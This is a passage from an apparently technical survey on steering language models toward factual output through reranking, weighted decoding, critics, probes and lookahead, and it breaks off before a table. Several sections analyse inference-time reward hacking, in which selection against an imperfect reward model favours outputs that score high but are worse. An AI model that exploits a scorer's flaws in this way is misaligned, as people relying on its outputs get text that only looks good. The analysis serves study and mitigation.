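The classic measurement of this rise and fall is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models rather than factuality classifiers. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, used them to choose among as many as 60,000 answers, and scored the chosen answers with the large model.

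The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. The following curve fitted the large model's score:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the language model usually writes. The constant α reflects the benefit of selection, and β reflects the damage. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β.

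Because d depends on the logarithm of N, it grows slowly, from 1.2 at ten candidates to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000. If quality peaks at ten candidates, the curve implies that the gain disappears at about 740. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. However, the scores they treated as the truth came from a model of the same type as the small ones, so the exact numbers may not apply to human judgments.

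Random error in the classifier can't easily explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then the share of the score's gain that is real equals

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If true quality and noise have equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. If the score is nearly all noise, almost none of the gain is real. This resembles the FactCC result, where reranking nearly doubled the score without improving the other metrics. But true quality never falls in this model. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better within the training data, the reward model could learn to reward length, and selecting from more candidates would then find answers that are far too long.

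Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, go further and call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The program can rank all outputs by score without ties, so that each output has a percentile between 0 and 1.
- One parameter, such as N, controls how hard the method selects, and increasing it always shifts probability towards higher scores. Formally, the ratio of an output's probability under harder selection to its probability under softer selection must increase with its score.
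- The rate at which the logarithm of an output's probability changes with that parameter is continuous and increases with the score.
- True quality has an upper and a lower limit.

According to the theorem, average true quality changes direction at most once as the number of candidates grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so calling a rise followed by a fall "inevitable" is too strong. That pattern occurs only if true quality increases with the score at the bottom of the range and decreases with it at the very top.

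Even the claim that accuracy changes direction only once is too broad. Suppose outputs are correct only if their scores lie between the 40th and 90th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th. Best-of-N meets all four conditions, yet accuracy is 51% with one candidate, 69% with three, 27% with 25, 70% with 250 and under 1% with 5,000. For best-of-N, the claim holds if average true quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls. Many classifiers plausibly fit this description, but checking it requires real labels.

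### Asking more judges

Asking several judges and accepting only what most of them accept can reduce errors, but how well this works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. When Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges.

Voting exaggerates whatever most judges believe. If 75% of judges would accept a certain wrong answer, one judge chosen at random rejects it a quarter of the time, but a large panel almost never does. Let T_k and F_k be the rates at which a majority of k judge calls accepts correct and wrong candidates. Extra calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when

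F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁

Voting does harm when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong candidates by a larger factor than that of correct ones. In Iyengar's example, 40% of candidates are correct, and every judge accepts the same 90% of these. Of the wrong candidates, 60% are each accepted by three-quarters of the judges, and the rest by 5% of the judges. A single judge accepts 47% of the wrong candidates on average, while a very large panel accepts 60%, so the ceiling on the share of accepted candidates that are correct falls from 56% to 50%.

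On MATH-500, with nine judge calls instead of one, wrong answers were accepted 1.05 times as often and correct answers 1.03 times as often. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling stayed at about 72% and final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, voting reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%. With 64 candidates, voting added 4.8 points to accuracy. More judges can help, but only if most of them detect the errors.

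A simple formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, on data that included comparisons of factual accuracy. This made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 4.9 independent ones at the first correlation and 2.6 at the second. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that using different model families doesn't eliminate the shared errors.

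Averaging scores instead of counting votes has the same weakness. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined five reward models whose initial training used different random seeds. When they used the combined score to rerank summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an unranked one 90% of the time, compared with 85% when they reranked with a single model. But when they used entailment models as a training reward for factual summaries, combining five gave little improvement. They suspect that all five gave high scores to short summaries, so averaging didn't remove the error.

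### From mathematics and code to factual text

Most of these measurements come from mathematics and code, where researchers can easily check thousands of outputs against a known answer or a set of tests. Whether the measurements apply to factuality depends on several conditions.

The ceiling applies whenever the classifier keeps accepting some wrong outputs, as current factuality judges do. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 accepted 73% of grounded responses and 32% of ungrounded ones. At those rates, the formula gives a ceiling of 49% on a prompt where only 30% of responses are grounded. The rates may well differ on difficult prompts, since Iyengar found that judges' error rates varied with question difficulty.

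Factual accuracy falls only if the classifier gives its very highest scores to text that is less factual than text scoring slightly lower. The classifier's overall accuracy doesn't show whether this happens, so people would have to check the top-scoring outputs from large pools of candidates. The FactCC experiment used only ten candidates, and Eisenstein and colleagues tested factuality rewards in training rather than in reranking. So there is good reason to expect a ceiling on factuality, but much less evidence about whether factuality would start to fall, and at what number of candidates.

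*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a hallucination detector as a reranker. The detector estimated the probability of error at every token, and the program chose the solution with the lowest average among ten. It was correct 31.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for majority voting and 56.4% for perfect selection. Because this test used only one pool size, it doesn't show how accuracy changes as the number of candidates grows. Judging each solution by its single most reliable token worked even better, which is odd for a factuality check because one reliable token doesn't rule out errors elsewhere in the text.

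The formulas also assume that candidates are independent for a given question. But a model that gets a date wrong may repeat the error in most of its samples, so 100 outputs might contain only a handful of different claims. The pool then behaves like a smaller one, and both the benefits and the harms of selection appear at a larger N than the formulas predict. Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers could bias the predictions, especially when N is large.

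Longer answers are less likely to be free of errors. An answer with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 36% chance of containing no errors. If success means an answer with no errors, p and the ceiling are both low for long answers. If the aim is a high share of true claims, quality is a matter of degree, so the accept-or-reject formula no longer fits, although the curves of Gao and colleagues could still fit.

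Finally, the classifier's error rates must be measured on output from the model it will guide. Iyengar found that a benchmark's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A factuality classifier tested on the obvious errors of a 2020 summariser may likewise have a much higher false acceptance rate on a current model's subtler errors. Iyengar's result is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that accepted solutions from weaker models are wrong more often, because weaker models also write far fewer correct programs. Even if only a small share of their wrong programs pass the tests, those can make up a larger share of all the programs that pass.

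### Softer and more cautious selection

The remedy that takes the least compute is to generate fewer candidates. With an accept-or-reject classifier, the program can stop at the first accepted candidate, since later ones are no more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's programming tests, this gave the same success rate with 5–25% less compute. With highest-score selection, someone has to use labelled examples to find the best number of candidates.

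Another option is to generate many candidates but rely less on the scores. Soft best-of-N chooses candidate i at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · scoreᵢ). At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. This λ is a guidance strength in the sense used earlier. If the score is the log of the classifier's probability and N is large, the method approximately samples from P(y | x) · P(c | y, x)^λ.

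Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best λ or N. The name refers to hedging a bet on the score, not to cautious wording. In one test, they used a score that matched true quality except among the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N. In a more realistic test, with small reward models trained on partly mislabelled data, soft selection reached the peak of the curve and avoided the decline.

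HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs true quality scores for a sample of outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could provide them, but for factuality that would help only if the stronger model didn't share the guide classifier's errors. If it did, people would have to check the facts. The best λ may also depend on the goal. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried four strengths on models that control robots, with 75 candidates each. When the program's predictions of the robot's movements contained errors, moderate strengths improved on ordinary best-of-N by what the paper describes as a modest amount, but no single strength was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

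Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead subtract a penalty for unfamiliar outputs. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the language model's typical responses. On an unusual response the prediction tends to be poor, and the size of the error becomes the penalty. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator, these were the accuracies at the best N and at N = 512:

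| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, whose training questions were used to produce the typical responses. On the other two benchmarks, the best method did not use the reward model. The penalty adds about as much computation as scoring the output, and training it requires prompts but no labelled answers. Accuracy depends somewhat on the penalty's weight. On GSM8K at N = 512, it was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8.

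Some of the improvement may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues discuss answers to two questions. For one, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format near the top, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom. For the other, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from near the bottom to first place. An accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is also worse than guessing would give, since many of its questions are multiple-choice. This suggests that many of the chosen answers were in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

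A preference for familiar text is riskier when the goal is factuality, because a popular misconception in a standard format would incur little penalty and could outrank a true but unusual statement.

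## Reweighting each next token

Weighted decoding uses the guide classifier while the language model is still generating text, whereas a reranker can only choose among finished texts. At every step, the classifier scores the text as it would read with each candidate token added, and these scores help determine the next token. The program can then avoid an error at the word where it would begin, without generating several complete answers.

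Each candidate token yₜ receives the score

log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) + λ · log P(c | y₁ … yₜ, x)

The left term comes from the language model and the right term from the guide classifier. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original values, so the formula is equivalent to multiplying the token's probability by the classifier's score raised to the power λ. The program either picks the token with the highest product or rescales the products into probabilities and samples a token.

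### How λ changes the winner

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is about to name the architect of a building. It gives a wrong name a probability of 0.60, the right name 0.30, and a vague phrase such as "an experienced architect" 0.10. The guide classifier scores them 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95. If each counts as a single token, the new probabilities are:

| λ | Wrong name | Right name | Vague phrase |
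|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| 1 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 43% | 57% |

The right name overtakes the wrong one at a λ of about 0.71 and falls behind the vague phrase at about 6.4. In general, a candidate with probability p₁ and score s₁ ties with a less probable but higher-scoring one (p₂ and s₂) at

λ = log(p₁/p₂) / log(s₂/s₁)

Sometimes no value of λ produces the right name. If the model had given the three candidates probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, the vague phrase would have both a higher probability and a higher score than the right name. The output would then switch from the wrong name to the vague phrase at a λ of about 1.9. Programs also normally use one λ for every step of every answer, so a value that corrects one name may be too weak for another and too strong for a third.

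A less specific statement is more likely to be true, so the classifier may be correct to score the vague phrase higher.

### What exact conditioning requires

At λ = 1 the rule is Bayes' rule applied to a single step, but only if the classifier's score is the probability that the finished text will be factual. Weng and colleagues write this probability as a sum over every possible continuation z:

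P(c | y₁ … yₜ, x) = Σ_z P(c | y₁ … yₜ, z, x) · P(z | y₁ … yₜ, x)

Suppose a model can reliably name a bridge's designer but often gets its opening year wrong. Exact conditioning would already favour "The bridge was designed by" over "The bridge opened in", although neither fragment contains an error.

With exact scores, choosing one token at a time gives the same distribution as conditioning on the whole text. The probability of each token becomes

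P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, c) = P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) · P(c | y₁ … yₜ, x) / P(c | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Multiplying these steps together cancels every intermediate score, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is P(y | x) · P(c | y, x) / P(c | x), the target that all the steering methods share. Greedy decoding can ignore each step's denominator because it is the same for every candidate token, but the denominator matters in beam search, which compares texts with different beginnings.

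The cancellation works only if the score of a partial text equals the average score of its one-token extensions, weighted by the language model's probabilities. Testing a guide classifier for this property requires no human labels. A classifier that fails the test cannot be estimating the right quantity, but one that passes may still be wrong about the facts.

A λ other than 1 also breaks the equivalence. For example, suppose one opening's continuations all score 0.5, while another's score 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Both average 0.5, so the stepwise rule treats them alike at any λ. But at λ = 2, the whole-text target gives the first opening a weight of 0.25 and the second 0.41, because it squares the scores before averaging them. *FUDGE* keeps λ at 1 for this reason. Most other methods tune it.

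*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) calls the exact method simple but impractical. Some methods instead complete the text before scoring it. Others score the partial text directly, but they need a classifier trained to do so, because one trained on complete texts may be unreliable on fragments. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete outputs may give partial ones arbitrary scores.

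Weng and colleagues replace the language model with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model that allows an exact sum over its continuations. This adds only about 10% to decoding time. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) improves the simple model by giving it the language model's representation of the text so far. The classifier in Weng and colleagues' method must be a product of one weight per token. Such a classifier may be adequate for detecting toxic language, their main test, but it can't check who did what, because it gives "Smith sued Jones" and "Jones sued Smith" the same score.

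### Following a classifier's gradient

The methods that established this approach date from 2019 to 2021 and steered topic, sentiment, formality and toxicity, not factuality. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, changed the language model's internal state instead of reweighting its tokens. A transformer stores numerical summaries of earlier tokens (keys and values) and uses them for each new prediction. At every step, the method

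1. runs a small classifier on the model's internal state to estimate whether the text has the desired property;
2. calculates the gradient, meaning how a small change in each stored number would affect the classifier's score;
3. shifts the stored numbers in the direction that raises the score, usually three to ten times;
4. computes the next-token probabilities from the shifted state and samples a token.

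This is close to the standard way of constructing an adversarial example, an input altered to change a classifier's output without changing the property it is meant to detect. For example, an attacker can calculate how each pixel in a picture affects an image classifier's score for "ostrich", then change all the pixels slightly to raise that score. The classifier then labels the picture an ostrich, though it looks the same to a person.

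Small changes to many numbers can add up to a large change in the classifier's score. If a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs with an average absolute weight of 0.1, shifting each input by 0.05 in the favourable direction raises the logit by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5, which moves the classifier from 50% to over 99% confidence. The gradient gives the changes that raise the score fastest, whether or not they make the text more factual.

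Dathathri and colleagues warned that unchecked steering soon produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". They penalized moving the next-token probabilities far from the original model's, and then sampled from a weighted geometric mean of the original and altered probabilities. Both measures protect against gibberish by keeping the text close to what the model would normally write, but the model can still produce a fluent false sentence if the classifier misjudges it as true.

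Weighted decoding is less prone to this problem because it chooses only among real tokens rather than searching the space of internal states. It still favours tokens the classifier overrates, and more strongly as λ rises.

### Scoring the candidate tokens

*FUDGE* rescores the 200 most probable next tokens without changing the model's internal state. Its classifier learns from the opening parts of complete texts, each given the label of the whole text. If a text turns out to be informal, even its neutral opening words count as an informal example. In a test on Shakespeare's couplets, where the second line had to fit the meter, rhyme and end a sentence, *FUDGE* succeeded 44% of the time, while the gradient method never succeeded.

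An ordinary classifier has to run separately for each candidate token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided this by using a small language model that can write in two modes, such as toxic and non-toxic. Bayes' rule turns the probabilities from the two modes into a classification:

P(c | y₁ … yₜ) = P(c) · P(y₁ … yₜ | c) / [P(c) · P(y₁ … yₜ | c) + P(not c) · P(y₁ … yₜ | not c)]

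One pass in each mode scores the entire vocabulary. Guided generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unguided model and 3.116 for the gradient method. Krause and colleagues raised the classifier's score to a power greater than 1, which they describe as a heuristic.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate models, an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. The token's original probability is multiplied by the ratio of their probabilities, raised to a power α that plays the role of λ:

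P(yₜ) · (P_expert(yₜ) / P_anti-expert(yₜ))^α

This design suits properties that show in word choice. A toxic comment uses different words from a polite one, and two small models can learn the difference. A false biography may differ from a true one only in a date, so models trained on true and false text could easily learn differences in style or subject rather than differences in accuracy. To check the date, they would need the source document or to have learned the fact in training.

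### Critics for text generated from data

Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, applied weighted decoding directly to groundedness. They used BART-base, a small model fine-tuned on the WebNLG dataset, to turn structured facts into sentences. For example, one input lists the length of a ship, the A-Rosa Luna, as 125,800 millimetres and its engine type as MTU Friedrichshafen. The human-written reference puts both facts in one sentence and converts the length to 125.8 metres.

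The guide classifier, or critic, reads the facts and the text so far and estimates whether they match. It judges only what is already on the page, "assuming future generation will be successful". Every prefix of a human-written reference served as a correct training example. The incorrect examples were synthetic, and Lango and Dušek made them in five ways:

- **Random word.** They replaced the last word of a prefix with a random one, as in "The A-Rosa operated".
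- **Random word or sentence.** They inserted a random word or sentence into the reference and used the prefixes from that point on.
- **Untuned model's guesses.** They replaced the last word with a likely next word from a language model that had not seen the facts.
- **Generator's guesses.** They did the same with the generator that the critic would later guide.
- **Generator's full outputs.** They let the generator write a complete text and used its prefixes from the point where it departed from the reference.

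During generation, the critic scored only the five most probable candidates for each next token. Its accuracy was low on the first few tokens and levelled off after about five, so λ rose in equal steps from 0.05 at the first token to 0.25 at the fifth and stayed there. This warm-up improved results with almost every critic.

Lango and Dušek measured the results with an entailment metric that was not used in the steering. They also had five experts annotate the outputs for 100 inputs without knowing which system wrote each output. A major hallucination was a fact that the data did not support.

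| Critic's synthetic errors | Validation accuracy | F1 | Entailment score | Outputs with major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | – | 0.841 | 40% |
| Random word | 96.9% | 0.970 | 0.855 | 30% |
| Random word or sentence | 98.4% | 0.975 | 0.868 | 29% |
| Untuned model's guesses | 93.1% | 0.798 | 0.859 | 29% |
| Generator's guesses | 92.0% | 0.718 | 0.834 | 37% |
| Generator's full outputs | 92.9% | 0.714 | 0.839 | 37% |

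Human annotators found that three critics reduced major hallucinations from 40% to about 30% of outputs, and the automatic metric also improved. The human result is uncertain because a drop from 40 to 30 in 100 would occur by chance about 14% of the time if the two sets of outputs were independent, although using the same inputs for both probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The random-word critic's improvement was larger on complicated inputs, at 15 percentage points for inputs with three or more facts and 20 for five or more. Annotators agreed fairly well on major hallucinations (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but poorly on minor ones (0.19) and on disfluencies (0.07).

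### Why accurate critics barely helped

The two critics trained on the generator's own text reduced major hallucinations by only three percentage points and slightly lowered the entailment score, even though their training data contained the kind of mistake they needed to prevent. The critic trained on the untuned model's guesses reduced major hallucinations by 11 points, although its validation accuracy was at most about a point higher than the other two critics' 92–93%.

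These accuracy figures are not comparable, which is part of the explanation. F1 combines precision and recall for one class of examples. The F1 and accuracy figures together imply that this class made up only about 9–18% of the validation examples for the two generator-based critics, compared with roughly half for the random-word critic. A generator-based critic could therefore have been 82–91% accurate by always giving the majority answer. F1 separates the three useful critics from the other two, but five critics are too few to show that it would do so elsewhere.

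The training labels were probably also at fault. One of Lango and Dušek's examples of an incorrect prefix is "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long". This statement is true and the data support it, but it counts as an error because the reference mentions the engine first. A good generator often departs from the reference by rephrasing it, so a critic trained on such departures partly learns to recognise unusual wording. Random words are much less realistic as mistakes, but they are nearly always wrong. This labelling problem may also explain why the critic trained on full outputs changed only 32% of the generator's texts, compared with 73% for the two most active critics.

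A poor critic can do harm, as happened on a second dataset, OpenDialKG, which pairs conversations with facts. Lango and Dušek used λ = 1 for this dataset. The random-word critic raised the entailment score from 0.748 to 0.796, but three of the five critics lowered it, the worst to 0.712. One of the three was the critic trained on the untuned model's guesses, which had worked well on WebNLG. A larger λ gives a critic's mistakes more influence, but the change of dataset may matter just as much.

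The small λ on WebNLG tightly limited what any critic could change. If a critic scores the wrong token 0.01 and the right one 0.99, a ratio of 99 to 1, then λ = 0.25 shrinks that ratio to 99^0.25, or about 3.2 to 1. The critic then can't reverse the ranking when the language model gives the wrong token four times the probability of the right one. At λ = 1, it could reverse the ranking for probability ratios of up to 99 to 1.

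This may explain why scoring 15 tokens instead of five made almost no difference, since few tokens below fifth place are probable enough for such a weak critic to promote. The shortlist would matter more at a high λ, because a token outside it can't be selected at any λ. Liu and colleagues' method has the same limit, because it discards improbable tokens before applying the expert and anti-expert.

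The critics worked better with beam search, perhaps because they had more acceptable alternatives to choose from. All five now produced some improvement, and the best raised the entailment score from 0.852 without a critic to 0.898. However, the critic trained on the generator's full outputs also made the texts noticeably less similar to the references.

### Labelling the start of an error

Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, tested another way of labelling prefixes. They guided Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, as it answered messages using a Wikipedia passage. If a training response is accurate for 12 words and then contains an invented date, *FUDGE* would label all its prefixes as bad, while Choi and colleagues label them as bad only from the date onward.

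The new labels worked better than *FUDGE*'s when both were used with weighted decoding. Groundedness, as scored by the held-out evaluator UniEval, was 75.7 without guidance, 83.5 with *FUDGE*'s labels, and 87.9 with the new labels. Human ratings are available only for *FUDGE*'s version. On a scale from 1 to 3, groundedness rose from 1.95 without guidance to 2.19, partly because the model copied more from the passage. Two of the three raters had co-written the paper.

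Exact conditioning needs the bad labels on harmless openings, which Choi and colleagues regard as noise. If 30% of the model's completions of an opening contain an error, *FUDGE*'s labels for that opening average 0.7, which is the correct score. Estimating this score requires many training texts from the same language model, and *FUDGE* used 10 million for its poetry test. The errors in Choi and colleagues' training data were synthetic, so averages over them would be a poor estimate of how often Flan-T5-XL makes errors. With such data, it makes sense to train the classifier on the simpler task of detecting whether an error has already occurred, but it then can't steer the model away from an opening that usually leads to one.

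### Detecting an error and preventing it

Newer models showed a similar gap between detection and control in experiments from 2026. The experiments used probes, so the results apply only indirectly to external classifiers.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe rated a random wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one 95% of the time. But when it chose among 12 solutions to the same problem, it picked a correct one 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice, 75% for majority voting and 88% for perfect selection.

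The difference between the two tests explains much of the drop. The 95% figure comes from comparing solutions to different problems, so a probe can do well by recognising hard problems. Yuan and colleagues also compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and their average scores differed by only 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, the probe would rank such a pair correctly about 65% of the time.

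Weighted decoding also depends on how the classifier scores candidate tokens relative to each other within a single prompt. If the classifier only detects that a question is difficult, it lowers the scores of all candidates after "The building was designed by" by a similar factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A useful test of a guide classifier would therefore compare its scores for a right and a wrong next token after the same prefix.

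Gradient guidance may also fail because pushing activations along the direction a classifier uses to detect errors may not correct them. Guidance from a linear classifier follows this direction because the gradient of the classifier's logit is its list of weights. When Yuan and colleagues removed the error direction from the activations, accuracy rose by at most four percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by six. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) shifted the activations of seven models along such a direction and did not correct a single wrong answer to a trivia question. They intervened at only one layer and one position, and the models ranged from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, so some may not have contained the right answers.

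Declining to answer is a fairer test of control because the model doesn't need to know the answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B questions about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but pushing the activations along the difference between the averages for each kind made the model invent more answers. Pushing them along another detection direction, based on the words that tend to open cautious and confident replies, reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Rotating that direction 15 degrees towards one that promotes refusals made the model refuse 73% and 60% of the questions in two new sets of invented items, but only 1.8% of questions about real ones. Steering could therefore reduce invented answers, but perfect detection did not show which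 direction to use.

### Token-level guidance since 2025

The direct evidence on external factuality classifiers that score individual tokens still seems to come mainly from the small models of 2023. Recent methods use related signals. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) compares the guided model's token probabilities with those of a reference model that has broader knowledge. If the guided model is much more confident in a group of tokens than the reference model, the method rejects the group and searches for a replacement. This improved Llama-2-7B-chat by 15.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by 11.2% on trivia questions. Some of this gain may come from the reference model's knowledge, so the relevant baseline is the reference model answering by itself.

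Other systems intervene inside the language model. *COMPASS* (2025) trains a hallucination detector on attention patterns and, when the risk is high, adjusts the parts of the network that draw on the supplied context. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) uses an external model to score text for hallucinated objects, but it scores segments longer than a single token, partly because cutting off a good description mid-word can lower its score.

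The computation required is one obstacle to using today's stronger classifiers in weighted decoding. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that the basic method needs a separate classifier query for every candidate token at every step. With five candidates per step, a 300-token answer takes 1,500 queries, which is practical with a small text encoder but not with a large language model. Some of these queries may be unnecessary. Ryu and colleagues found an internal signal in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that rises at names, numbers and answers and stays near zero at function words. If a program queried the classifier only where this signal rises, and those points made up a tenth of the answer, the number of queries would fall to 150.

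## Scoring unfinished text: lookahead, tree search and rollback

Only a finished claim can be true or false, but a program that guides the model as it writes has to choose between fragments. It can provisionally complete each fragment and score the result, or score the fragment directly with a classifier trained on fragments. It can also wait until a claim is complete and delete it if it looks wrong.

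### Completing the text before scoring it

Besides reranking finished summaries, Wan and colleagues tested lookahead. At each step, the program takes the five most probable next tokens, lets the summariser write a whole summary from each, and scores the results. It then discards the completions and keeps only the winning token. Each candidate token receives the score

log P(y₁ … yₜ | x) + w · max h(y₁ … yₜ₊ₗ, x)

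Here h is the guide classifier's score for the completed summary, l is the number of tokens added to complete it, and w is the guidance strength. The maximum matters only if the program tries several completions per token. In the main experiments, it generated one completion per token by greedy decoding and used the word-matching metric BS-Fact as the guide.

Wan and colleagues tried weights from 5 to 55 and chose 25 for CNN/DM and 55 for XSum. If BS-Fact runs from 0 to 1, then at a weight of 55, a completion score 0.01 higher offsets a token probability 1.7 times lower. Since 55 was the largest weight tried, a larger one might have worked better on XSum.

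They also tested whether the completions were necessary, by applying the same metric directly to the partial summary. These are the results for greedy decoding on XSum:

| What the guide scored | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE (errors) | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no guidance) | 89.28 | 23.53 | 65.35 | 36.51 |
| The partial summary | 89.39 | 23.43 | 64.06 | 36.55 |
| The completed summary | 89.71 | 24.21 | 60.46 | 37.17 |

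Scoring partial summaries achieved about a quarter of the reduction in DAE errors and almost none of the gain in QuestEval that scoring completions did. On CNN/DM, it lowered QuestEval from 59.13 to 58.65 and did not raise even BS-Fact, the score it was meant to increase. One probable reason is that BS-Fact averages over all the words in the summary. The partial candidates differ in a single token, so their scores are nearly equal, whereas their completions can differ in many words.

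Lookahead worked best with beam search. On XSum, this combination raised BS-Fact, the guiding metric, by 1.33 points and cut errors on DAE, a held-out metric, by 13.45. Both improvements were almost twice those from using BS-Fact to choose among ten finished summaries. The DAE error rate of 50.04 was also slightly lower than the 50.82 from picking the best of ten by DAE itself, so lookahead must have found summaries that were not among the ten. FactCC again barely changed, from 22.97 to 23.38.

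Human raters judged 56.5% of the XSum summaries written with lookahead fully factual, compared with 43.5% for beam search and 49.5% for reranking by the composite metric. Major errors fell from 44.5% to 31.5%. Lookahead's gain over beam search was 26 summaries out of 200. If the two sets of ratings were independent, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 1% of the time. The 14-summary lead over reranking is less certain, because chance would produce a difference that large about 16% of the time. On CNN/DM, where beam search already reached 98.0%, lookahead reached 98.5%.

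Raters found the summaries more informative than those from beam search, so the summaries didn't become more factual by leaving out important information. On a scale from −100 to 100, they scored 17.7 for informativeness on XSum, compared with 1.8 for beam search, and 31.0 on CNN/DM, compared with 8.5. But raters often disagreed about which summary was most informative, with agreement scores of 0.32 and 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement.

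The summaries stayed closer to the article's wording. On the 200 XSum articles, abstractiveness, a measure of how little a summary copies, fell by 7.27%, while the share of fully factual summaries rose by 29.89% in relative terms. These percentages measure different things, so it means little that the gain is four times the loss, as Wan and colleagues point out. Adding abstractiveness to the guide, with a weight of 0.25 against 0.75 for BS-Fact, recovered some of the loss but slightly reduced groundedness.

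The main drawback is speed. Lookahead took 3.00 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 for greedy decoding and 0.77 for reranking. To generate summaries faster, Wan and colleagues trained a new summariser on the summaries lookahead had produced. It took 0.49 seconds and kept 57% of the reduction in DAE errors, but training it loses the advantage of leaving the language model unchanged.

### Judging the fragment itself

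Lookahead samples only one of a text's possible endings. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, object that this penalises good fragments for errors that appear only in that ending. The model would write this greedy ending if guidance stopped after the fragment, but guidance continues, and a later step might avoid the error.

Errors in later text may help reveal errors in earlier text. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) found that a hallucinated sentence makes later sentences more likely to be hallucinated, an effect known as snowballing. Hallucination detectors were generally more accurate when they also read sampled future sentences, and reading further ahead helped more.

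Harary and colleagues instead trained a one-billion-parameter entailment model to judge fragments directly. They count a fragment as supported if the source would support some sensible completion of it. In one of their examples, the article is about a former goalkeeper called Nicky, so "Former goalkeeper" is supported and "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" is not. To build training examples, they located the first unsupported phrase in a summary, then labelled fragments that end before it as supported and fragments that include it as unsupported.

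The extra training helped, but early errors remained hard to detect. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unsupported fragments:
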